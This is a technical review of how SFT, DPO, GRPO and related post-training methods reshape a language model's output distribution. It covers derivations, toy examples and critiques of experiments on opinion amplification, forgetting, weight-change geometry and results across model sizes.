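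The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a convex family of policies and some regularity conditions. In the accompanying picture, training alternates between two complete steps, keeping only the right answers and then fitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient steps on logits differ because they multiply each answer's advantage by its probability. Natural policy gradient removes this factor, so it would keep B twice as likely as C.

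A designer can also set the ratios between successful responses directly. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) warns that comparing one winner with one loser can collapse a model onto a single successful strategy. Its loss has a setting that controls how closely successful responses keep the ratios they had under the reference model, and lower values make their probabilities more equal.

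Any particular response of a few hundred tokens is rare, so rarity is more useful as a property of kinds of response, such as a final answer or a method of solution. Suppose a fifth answer, E, is the only right one and starts with a probability of one in a million. SFT on E pushes its logit up at a rate of almost 1. DPO with E as the chosen response initially pushes the logit up at a rate of β/2, however rare E is. GRPO with 64 responses per group draws E in about one group in 15,600, so E will probably stay rare unless training on other answers raises its probability through shared parameters.

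This obstacle comes from sampling, not the objective. The tilted distribution would give E a probability above 99.99% with β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and about 2% with β = 0.1.

Calling both DPO and GRPO "preference training" obscures a difference in what they determine about the output distribution. When comparisons are incomplete, DPO fixes the ratios between response probabilities but not their absolute levels. GRPO without a KL penalty instead fixes the total probability of correct answers, without determining how it is divided among them.

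Even for DPO, the freedom comes from missing comparisons and the shape of the loss. Suppose people follow the Luce choice rule, choosing between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under some implicit distribution. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that a model fitted to such choices can recover the whole distribution, including each response's absolute probability. In that case, preferences define a target distribution much as demonstrations do.

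The paper doubts that people follow the rule exactly. It notes that someone who writes only long answers gives each one a tiny probability, so under the rule they could prefer short answers they would almost never write.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) shows that preference objectives differ mainly in the weights they put on the chosen and rejected gradients. In DPO, both weights depend on the same margin. Losses that act on the two responses separately can lower the probability of the rejected response without also lowering that of the chosen one.

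### Two meanings of "dense"

The word "dense" causes similar confusion, because it can mean that every token has its own target, as in SFT, or only that the gradient reaches every token. DPO and GRPO are dense only in the second sense, because both apply a single weight to a whole response, as the definitions in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) show for GRPO. The exception is any opening that DPO's chosen and rejected responses share, where the pushes up and down cancel and leave no gradient.

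At a single token, a positive weight in DPO or GRPO moves the logits exactly as an SFT step would, towards the token in the response. The methods differ in when this push stops. In SFT, the average push on a token is zero when the model's probability for it matches the data. In DPO, the push shrinks as the margin between two whole responses grows, and in GRPO it is zero when every response in the group has the same reward. Neither the DPO nor the GRPO condition specifies a probability for any particular token.

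Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few parameters because a low-precision number format rounded small updates to zero. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. The apparent sparsity is why people sometimes also use "dense" to distinguish SFT, which they believe changes most parameters, from reinforcement learning.

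### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss, yet it produces the purest reweighting of any method so far, so the loss alone doesn't determine whether training reshapes or reweights. Suppose a developer samples many answers from the starting model, removes the wrong ones and trains to convergence. The trained model gives B two thirds of the time and C one third. The starting model determines this distribution. B and C keep their original ratio, and no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of 2.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always right, this filtering gives the one closest to the starting model, as measured by KL(π‖π_start).

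*DeepSeekMath* distinguishes this from an online version, which draws new samples from the model as it trains. The online version is also a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Its average update to each logit is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), the same as for GRPO without division, clipping or a KL penalty. Wrong answers have zero weight, but their logits still fall because training on the sampled right answers lowers them.

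The offline and online versions use the same loss and differ only in how often the developer collects new samples. Their first step is the same, apart from sampling noise. After that, the offline version's target stays fixed and it ends with B twice as likely as C, while the online version's target moves with the model and B's probability gradually approaches 1.

In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) also use SFT to reweight the distribution. They weight the loss according to reward so that the model fits the tilted distribution. On the four-answer prompt with β = 0.5, this would mean sampling answers from the reference model and counting each right one e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as a wrong one. SFT on these weighted answers converges to the tilted distribution. The method needs enough samples to include the rare good answers, and a correction if the samples don't come from the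 reference model. Du and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.16% over DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### GRPO as a comparison of pairs

DPO and GRPO look different on the page, but with right-or-wrong rewards both of them compare pairs. Suppose a group of K responses has m correct and n wrong ones. The advantages are √(n/m) for each correct response and −√(m/n) for each wrong one. Adding up the weighted gradients gives:

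GRPO update = (√(mn)/K) × average over all correct–wrong pairs of [∇ log π(correct) − ∇ log π(wrong)]

With two correct responses out of eight, there are twelve correct-incorrect pairs and the factor in front is 0.433. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the corresponding form of the objective with clipping. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient without clipping and compares it with DPO's gradient, which contains the same differences, each weighted by βσ(−m), where m is the pair's margin.

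This equivalence holds only if the group contains at least one correct and one wrong response, updates are made on whole responses, and there is no KL penalty or division by length. If rewards are graded instead of right-or-wrong, the update is still a sum over pairs, but each pair's weight is proportional to the gap between its two rewards.

Truong and colleagues prove that DPO and GRPO updates are both sums of the same pair differences with positive weights. This does not establish their conclusion that DPO preserves "the same optimization direction as GRPO", because different positive weights can produce different directions. For example, suppose the group is A, A, B, C, and DPO with β = 1 has already brought the margin of B over A to 3, while C's margin over A is still 0. GRPO pushes B and C up equally, but DPO pushes C up about ten times as hard as B, because the weight DPO gives a comparison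 shrinks as its margin grows.

The source of the preference pairs also matters. Truong and colleagues trained an agent that answers questions using search and other tools, with their own version of DPO that used fresh samples instead of a fixed data set. The agent scored 61.6% on the question-answering benchmark Bamboogle and 30.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 69.6% and 40.0% when trained with a form of GRPO. The DPO version used only the best and worst of every four attempts, which could explain some of the gap.

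### SFT as reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, approach the boundary from the other side and argue that SFT learns a hidden reward, just as DPO does. They begin with a model that should match the demonstrators' distribution without moving far from the reference model:

minimise D(π, data) + β × KL(π‖π_ref)

D can be any of a broad family of measures of difference. A standard duality turns this problem into a search over reward functions, in which the best policy for each reward is the tilted distribution. The reward is then β log(π/π_ref) plus terms that cancel later. D is chosen to be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. After substituting for the reward and D, the only part of the objective that training can change is the average of β log π(y | x) over the demonstrations,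 which is the SFT objective.

The last step omits the duality's restriction on rewards, which for total variation must lie between −½ and +½. The general proof includes a restriction of this kind, but the derivation of SFT lets the log-ratio grow without limit. If every demonstration is C and β = 1, solving the original problem raises C's probability from 0.15 to 0.32, while SFT raises it to 1. The two objectives are equivalent only without the bound on the reward, which kept the model near its reference.

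Without the bound, the result is true but not specific to SFT, because every distribution is the tilted distribution for a reward equal to its own log-ratio to the reference model. The result again shows reweighting only in the loosest sense.

The derivation led Wang, Cheng and colleagues to try a lower learning rate for SFT, because nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model near its reference. In the best case, this raised the model's win rate after a later DPO stage from 15.6% to 21.5%.

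They also tried alternating short stages of SFT and DPO. Each return to SFT lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, first from 7.0% to 5.1%, then from 11.3% to 8.9%, and finally from 12.9% to 8.4%. They take this as a sign that the two objectives conflict, although the SFT and DPO stages also used different data.

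## Experiments that compare the methods on the same data

Each method's objective shows which way it pushes probabilities, but not how far it moves them in a real network, where responses share parameters and training stops early. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that change only the method. These are hard to arrange because the methods need different inputs. Identical settings can also make the comparison unfair, since a learning rate that suits one loss can be far too low for another.

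### Training on mixed opinions

The study of political leanings by Liu and colleagues comes closest to holding the data fixed. They started from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers from different demographic groups, and kept the questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half of each set for training, with 25 rewordings per question.

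Each training set had eleven versions, in which the share of examples favouring the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same. For SFT, the favoured answer was the demonstration. For DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the favoured one was the chosen response. For GRPO, the program picked the favoured answer at random each time a question came up, with the probability of picking the first group's answer equal to that version's share, and scored all eight sampled responses against it.

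The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. All five training paths began with SFT, which taught the models to reply with an option number. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The data mixture varied only in the last stage of each path, and all earlier stages used balanced data.

The optimiser settings differed more than the data did. SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO, and the longer paths received more training in total.

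Liu and colleagues scored a model by taking its most likely option for each question and calculating how often it matched the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither group. Amplification is how much further this share is from 50% than the training mixture is. If 70% of the examples favour Democrats and the model's answers match Democrats on 85% of questions, amplification is 15 points. The highest possible average over the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90% is 25 points. A model that stayed at 50% whatever the data contained would average −25.

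The scores in the table are averages over three models and three topics, for questions that appeared in the training data in reworded form. Confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy over the answer options to its maximum, so it is 0 when the model spreads probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option.

| Training path | Average amplification, points | Range over nine cases | Confidence after balanced data |
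|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | nearly 0.8 |

Every training path amplified the majority on average, and the two that ended in GRPO amplified it least. Amplification was negative in only one of the 45 cases, which was Qwen3 on the education questions after GRPO and then DPO. On questions that training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the majority in the data, but more weakly, and amplification was negative in 43 of 45 cases. Their leaning shifted mainly between mixtures of 30% and 70% and then levelled off.

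### Where the amplification comes from

Because the score counts only the most likely answer, a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would be scored as siding with the majority on every question. High amplification after SFT is therefore compatible with the forward KL target, under which the model reproduces the mixture as probabilities. The models' confidence after SFT also fits this target, since it was near its maximum when all the data pointed one way and low when the data were balanced. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores from full answer distributions, amplification fell for all five paths, most of all for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the paths can change with the choice of score.

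DPO can amplify a majority in the probabilities themselves. If the labels on a question split 60–40, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6, where the margin m is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, the value in this study, the log-odds between the two answers must change by ten times the margin, or 4.05, which multiplies the odds by 58. A model that starts with even odds would then give the majority answer 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would give that answer 60% of the time, the same as in the data.

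Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the general formula. If a fraction ε of the labels favours the less popular response, the log-odds under DPO settle at (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). Without any such labels, they keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. To test this, the researchers flipped the labels on 5%, 10% and 20% of the pairs in a data set of mathematics solutions. DPO's final log-odds were 114, 97 and 64, compared with 1,041 on clean data. The formula gives about 130, 97 and 61 if β is replaced by an effective value fitted to the clean run. That single value fits all three noise levels reasonably well, but it could not be calculated from the theory in advance.

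GRPO's low amplification is more surprising. Siding with the majority always earns the highest average reward, and this study used no KL penalty, so a run that reached its optimum would amplify as much as possible. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO stops short because it has too little signal to learn from when most of the eight samples choose the same option and their rewards barely differ. DPO makes a model confident even on balanced data, so a GRPO stage that follows it starts with little variety in its samples. When DPO comes second, it learns from fixed pairs and doesn't need that variety, so amplification stays high.

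This explanation agrees with the rule that a group with equal rewards has zero advantages, but no experiment here tested it directly, for example by sampling more varied responses. A low learning rate alone does not explain the result, because DPO ran at the same rate and amplified strongly. The models also differed in confidence after SFT and then GRPO on balanced data, with Qwen3 remaining unsure of its answers (confidence 0.26) and OLMo-2 almost certain. Across the topics, amplification was 1 to 3 points for Qwen3 and 11 to 14 for OLMo-2.

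A model can also have low amplification without having learned the mixture for each question. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, confidence stayed above 0.85 at every mixture. These models gave the same answer to a given question nearly every time, and came close to the right proportions only because they gave different groups' answers to different questions.

### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each answer, whichever group it came from, while for GRPO the models wrote their own. Most of the amplification disappeared, and the share of answers matching a group rose roughly in line with that group's share of the data.

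Confidence on individual questions was no lower, staying close to 1 at every mixture, probably because the written reasoning had already reached one option before the model gave a number. The written reasoning may also explain the lower amplification. In direct answering, a model that has learned the mixture always ranks the majority's option first. In the reasoning version, the program picked the most likely next token at each step. Many different arguments lead to each option, so the most likely opening words may not lead to the more likely option.

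### Removing a preference, and the order of training

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a trained preference with further training. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked for every Qwen3 and OLMo-2 starting model, as it had for the Llama models described earlier. With DPO or GRPO as the second stage, at most two of the eleven starting models for each base model could not be brought to an even balance with any data mixture. The three-stage paths failed more often. DPO followed by GRPO failed for four Llama, five Qwen3 and eight OLMo-2 starting models. GRPO followed by DPO failed for three Llama, seven Qwen3 and no OLMo-2 starting models.

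The objectives explain much of this. SFT on balanced data trains the model towards a 50–50 split, whatever its initial preference. DPO on balanced data has its lowest loss at a margin of zero, where the model keeps the odds of the reference model (here, the model at the start of the DPO stage). The optimum therefore preserves the existing preference, and a higher learning rate would not change that optimum. In GRPO, balanced rewards raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it, and a model that always gives the same answer gets no training signal.

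The amount of opposing data that DPO and GRPO needed is harder to interpret, because SFT had the advantage of a much higher learning rate. The path with DPO followed by GRPO amplified new opinions least and kept old ones most. A last stage that changed the model only a little would explain both results.

Training order also had effects that the agreement score doesn't capture. Some Llama models trained in two stages ended neutral after a neutral first stage, while others ended neutral after a first stage that had given them a clear leaning. Both kinds agreed with the two groups about equally often. But when a prompt told the models to disregard their instructions and pick the opposing group's answer, 58% of the relevant answers changed in the models with a neutral first stage, compared with only 5% to 7% in those that had first acquired a leaning.

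Another test scaled down the weight changes from the final stage. This switched 48% to 59% of the relevant answers when the final stage had reversed the earlier preference, and at most 1% when it had kept that preference. Partly undoing a reversal should restore some of the old answers, so the result is partly due to the test's design, but it shows that the final stage had not erased the earlier preference.

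Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the Llama models' answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, none of which asked for opinions. The smaller models picked up some of their teacher's preferences, regardless of how the teacher had been trained.

### Variety in solving logic problems

SFT on a mixture of opinions leaves a model uncertain because the data contain two answers to the same question. Something similar may have happened in the solver experiment by Erata and colleagues, where SFT made the model's first decisions more varied but DPO alone did not.

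The task was to help a program decide whether a logical formula can be true. The language model picked a variable, and the program split the formula into one case where the variable is true and one where it is false. A conventional solver then tried each case for five seconds. If it failed, the model picked another variable and the program split that case again, for up to 30 minutes per formula.

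SFT and DPO used different training responses. SFT trained on 4,332 decisions by a 120-billion-parameter teacher model, while DPO trained on 9,012 preference pairs from a search over possible splits, with reasoning written by the same teacher. SFT's learning rate was also twice DPO's.

| Method of choosing variables | Entropy of first choice, bits | Problems solved per run, average | Problems solved in at least one of five runs |
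|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 42.8 | 46 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 41.8 | 47 |
| SFT | 1.93 | 46.0 | 51 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.78 | 47.4 | 53 |
| Random choice | 2.31 | 45.6 | 52 |
| Best fixed rule over five runs | 0.23 | 51.6 | 53 |

Entropy measured over five runs cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so random choice scores close to the maximum. The starting model made the same first choice in two runs on 70% of problems, compared with 68% after DPO and 12% after SFT.

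Picking variables at random solved almost as many problems per run as the SFT model and one more over five runs. Much of the SFT model's gain over five runs may therefore come from trying different splits rather than from having learned which splits are good. Its speed may also have helped. Over all five runs, the SFT model spent 16 hours deciding, compared with 42 for the DPO model and 62 for the starting model, so the solver had more of each 30-minute limit left.

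The SFT model solved seven problems that the starting model had never solved, three of which the teacher had solved, but it failed on two that the starting model had solved. The DPO model solved one more problem in total than the starting model, probably by luck. It solved nine problems in some runs but not others. On six of these, a successful run and a failed run made the same first choice, and 11 of the 19 successful runs on the nine problems finished in the last ten minutes.

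Erata and colleagues suggest that the teacher gave different answers to similar formulas, and that the smaller model learned the average of those answers through SFT. This matches the earlier case of a model that cannot distinguish two prompts. It would also explain why the trained model's first choices were more varied than the teacher's, which had an entropy of 1.13 bits. A possible explanation for the DPO result is that, in the simplest case, DPO only moves probability between the two variables in a pair. If neither is the model's usual pick, the probability of that pick doesn't change.

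### Following the text or following memory

Language models sometimes answer from memory even when the prompt contains a text that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and measured how often it followed the text. They tested it on facts that the starting model knew, each paired with a text stating something false. Counting only the cases where it gave either the true answer or the text's false one, the starting model followed the text 55.8% of the time.

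| Training | Training data | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | Ordinary questions | 0.6 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stressing the evidence | Ordinary questions | 1.7 |
| GRPO, rewarded for following the text | Conflicting texts | 0.8 |
| SFT without conflicts | Ordinary questions | 2.5 |
| SFT, 78% conflicts | Mostly conflicting texts | 6.3 |
| DPO | 4,500 pairs on conflicting texts | 9.2 |

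The third and fourth rows each come from a single training run, and the others each come from four. DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4% on a second test, which was built in the same way as DPO's training pairs. The first test is a fairer comparison because its questions came from a different source than the training pairs.

The ranking is weak evidence about the objectives, because most GRPO runs neither trained on conflicts nor received a reward for following the text. They improved at answering ordinary questions, which is what their reward measured. The GRPO run in the third row is the closest comparison with SFT on conflicts, and it gained only 0.8 points. DPO also had three times as many examples as SFT and made three passes through them instead of two. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that objective, data and training budget vary together.

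Lack of variety in the sampled answers may again explain GRPO's small gains. For about 61% of the training prompts, every answer in the group received the same reward. A short round of SFT before GRPO raised the share of prompts with at least one text-following answer in eight samples from 38% to 45%, but about 62% of groups still had identical rewards. GRPO then added 0.1 points. This was a weak test of the explanation because the extra SFT barely changed how often rewards were identical.

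Gupta and Gupta also tested the model's 336 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They disabled the heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for following the text. In each of the six trained models they examined, seven or eight of the top eight were the same as in the starting model. None of these heads were among those that mattered most for a task that required recalling facts from memory.

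In a second test, Gupta and Gupta calculated the average difference between the starting model's internal activations when it followed the text and when it followed its memory. Adding this difference to the starting model's activations made it follow the text on 56.9% of items, compared with 46.0% for a random change of the same size. This recovered 35% of DPO's gain without any training. Subtracting the difference from the trained models' activations lowered the rate to 42.5% after DPO and 26.7% after SFT on conflicts, compared with 70.1% and 67.2% for a random change.

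The adding test is better evidence than the subtraction test, which took both trained models below the starting model's rate of about 46%. The subtraction therefore removed more than training had added and doesn't isolate the gain. The overlap in attention heads shows that training left these heads in place, but not that they produced the gains, because the GRPO models had the same overlap and hardly improved. Still, the results count against a sharp division in which preference training strengthens what a model already does and SFT builds something new. Both appear to have strengthened an existing tendency here, although the adding test leaves 65% of DPO's gain unexplained.

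### The direction of weight changes

Another way to compare the methods is to measure how they change the weights. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model separately with each of six losses on the same mathematics solutions. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weight changes, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

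The weight changes from ordinary SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and a reward-weighted version of SFT had similarities of at least 0.97. Dynamic fine-tuning differed more. An offline form of GRPO, which learned from the fixed solutions instead of fresh samples, added a component of its own but stayed in the same region as SFT, and the loss didn't rise along a straight line between the two models' weights. DPO's weight change was at right angles to the others, and the loss rose partway along the straight lines between its weights and those of the other models. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that most offline reinforcement learning for reasoning is effectively SFT.

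The abstract describes the training setup as the same throughout, but DPO ran at a tenth of the other methods' learning rate. A tenfold change in the learning rate altered both the direction and the size of the weight change, so the learning rate accounts for part of DPO's distinctive geometry. It also confounds the accuracy results. DPO scored 93.5% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, against 87% to 88% for the other methods. DPO roughly kept the starting model's accuracy while the SFT-type methods fell below it, but smaller steps would help preserve accuracy under any loss.

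Even with equal learning rates, the direction of a weight change is a poor guide to the output distribution, because many different weights produce the same outputs. Two runs of the same loss with different random seeds also had a low cosine similarity, because they trained small added matrices that started from random values. A right angle between two weight changes is therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently. A similarity of 0.97 is stronger evidence that two methods learned the same thing, but cosine similarity does not measure the size of the change, and a larger step in the same direction can produce a much more concentrated distribution. Only sampling from the models or comparing their probabilities can show whether their output distributions differ.

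### Rankings at different sizes

A comparison at one model size may not hold at another. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K with a shared code base. The table shows accuracy in percent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response.

| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO | GRPO |
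|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 | not run |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 | not run |

SimPO went from last place to first, and SFT went from first among the offline methods to last. Answer formatting explains most of this reversal, which Li attributes to scale. The scoring rule accepts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Under a looser rule that accepts other formats, the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%. At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule raises SFT's score by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lowers SimPO's by 4.9 points to about 80.9%. This shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6.

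The methods also learned from different responses. SFT imitated the solutions supplied with the data set, the preference methods compared the model's own solutions, and GRPO used fresh samples. Imitating someone else's solutions could easily change how a model formats its answers. Every method had the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but this does not mean they were equally well tuned. At 7 billion parameters, Li trained small added matrices instead of the full weights, at a rate 200 times lower than Liu and colleagues used for SFT with this technique. SFT may have gained only 0.6 points because the model had barely trained. Compute differed too, with GRPO taking about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters.

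A software bug had also made repeated runs identical for the methods that learn from fixed data. Li fixed it and repeated the main comparisons at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the reversal at 7 billion is still based on effectively one run per method.

The differences between methods nearly disappeared on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. All the models were trained only on GSM8K, so much of the difference between methods was probably specific to that test.

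Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at this size, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. Li estimates that choosing a better loss gains about one point. The evidence doesn't support such a small figure, because the best variant was 4.1 points ahead of DPO and repeated runs of DPO varied by about 2 points. Li also used the variants' published default settings instead of tuning them.

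### Rankings on different data

Xu and colleagues compared eight preference methods on two data sets, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each method five times, with default settings for the established ones. One data set contained mathematics solutions that the models had written themselves (on-policy data), and the other was UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. For a DeepSeek model, SimPO was 25.4 points more accurate than DPO at preferring the better response on the mathematics pairs, but only 5.8 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. The data sets also differ in subject and size, so the larger gap on the mathematics pairs can't be attributed to on-policy data alone.

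Better ranking of pairs also did little to improve responses. For the DeepSeek model trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. DPO beat SFT on IFEval by 0.8 to 2.0 points across the three models. The comparison did not include GRPO. On AIME problems, the correlation between the size of a model's margins and its accuracy was only about 0.13.

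The same paper gives a theoretical reason why preference methods differ from SFT. With two possible responses, SFT reduces the probability of the bad one at a rate that shrinks with the square of that probability, while according to the paper, DPO's rate shrinks only in proportion to it. This difference depends on β. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the DPO loss is −log σ(log-odds), which equals the SFT loss, −log π(chosen), so the two methods change the probabilities in the same way. With β = 0.1, DPO's rate shrinks much more slowly than SFT's as the bad response becomes rare.

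The explicit push against rejected responses seems to matter more in real models, which have far more than two possible responses. When Xu and colleagues removed that push from DPO, held-out accuracy on the mathematics data levelled off at 66%. With a quarter of the usual push, it rose to about 99%. With the full push, on a harder set of examples, accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% over three runs.

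## Training on the model's own outputs and distance from the starting model

Teaching a model a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and most comparisons show more of it after SFT than after reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2025, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, trace the difference to where the training responses come from. They disagree about whether the KL divergence between the starting and trained models can predict how much a model forgets.

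### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. The SFT solutions came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

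A single learning rate could favour one method, so the researchers trained dozens of models per method and compared each method's best trade-offs. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT considerably reduced performance on the old tasks, most of all when training on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop elsewhere. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

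Testing what determines forgetting takes hundreds of finished training runs, which is too expensive with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem. They pretrained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many output distributions were equally accurate. For SFT, they chose arbitrarily among the correct labels, for example using 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label.

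The loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve for all the methods when plotted against KL(start‖trained) on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two SFT labellings gave different trade-offs but fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well (R² between 0.34 and 0.58), as did changes in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55).

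For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. A zero average is not evidence of noise, because errors average zero in any least-squares fit with a constant term.

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its target is close to that model. To test this in the toy network, the researchers calculated, for each image, the distribution closest to the starting model's that always gives a correct answer. They then drew labels from it and ran ordinary SFT on them. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a second test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest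 that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the loss used to reach it, at least in a network with ten possible outputs.

### The nearest way to be right

On the four-answer prompt, models that always answer correctly can be at different distances from the starting model. The closest one keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between B and C, and has the KL(trained‖start) of 0.80 calculated earlier. A model that always answers C has a KL of 1.90. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, so a demonstrator who always writes C moves it toward this more distant target, with no way of knowing that it is farther away.

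The theorem in *RL's Razor* shows that policy gradients find the 0.80 solution if each round of training fits the model's right samples exactly, or if the fitting errors over all rounds add up to a finite total. Ordinary gradient steps on the four answers don't meet this condition, because the error after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/t and the total grows without limit. As the earlier calculations showed, these steps let B keep gaining on C instead. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that real networks may not meet the theorem's geometric assumptions.

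There is also a mismatch of direction. The theorem concerns KL(trained‖start), while the forgetting law uses KL(start‖trained). The second, as shown earlier, is infinite for every model that is always right. The formula for the oracle target has the same problem if one takes it literally. It is more useful to compare models that are right 99% of the time:

| Model, right 99% of the time | KL(trained‖start) | KL(start‖trained) |
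|---|---|---|
| B and C kept at 2 to 1 | 0.74 | 1.85 |
| GRPO with exact averages and no KL penalty | 0.98 | 2.15 |
| C 98%, B 1% | 1.77 | 2.94 |

Both orders of the KL divergence rank the three models the same way, and for a given accuracy both are smallest when the right answers keep their starting proportions. In the toy experiment, KL(trained‖start) predicted forgetting almost as well as the other order, with an R² of 0.93, so the mismatch has a limited effect. GRPO ends up much closer to the starting model than SFT on C does, though not at the closest point.

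The order of the two models in the KL does affect how much it rises with accuracy. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, with B and C still at 2 to 1, increases KL(start‖trained) from 1.85 to 3.11, a bigger increase than moving nearly everything to C produces. It seems unlikely that removing the last traces of a wrong answer would harm a model's other skills more than switching to an unfamiliar right one, which is a reason not to extend the fitted curve far beyond the runs behind it.

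### Fresh samples or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in using fresh samples from the model and in pushing down wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Responses from other models | Fresh samples from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses only | SFT | 1–0 REINFORCE |
| Wrong responses pushed down as well | SimPO | GRPO |

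REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. Its 1–0 version gives right responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which makes it the online form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. SimPO training used the SFT demonstrations as the chosen responses and another model's mistakes as the rejected ones.

The 1–0 version behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained on fresh samples, with GRPO or the 1–0 version, had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model and had forgotten less than models trained with SFT or SimPO. Lowering the probability of wrong responses made little difference to forgetting.

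The table covers only one task and one model. Its offline responses were generated before training and did not come from the model being trained, so the test cannot separate the effect of a response's source from the effect of its age. *Retaining by Doing* includes the intermediate case, in which a model trains on its own outputs, collected once before training.

### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues used bell curves on a line to examine why the labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" seem to lead to the wrong prediction about which method does better. In the ideal distribution, an "old" peak at −3 represented existing skills and held 75% of the probability, while a "new" peak at 3.5 represented the task to learn and held the rest.

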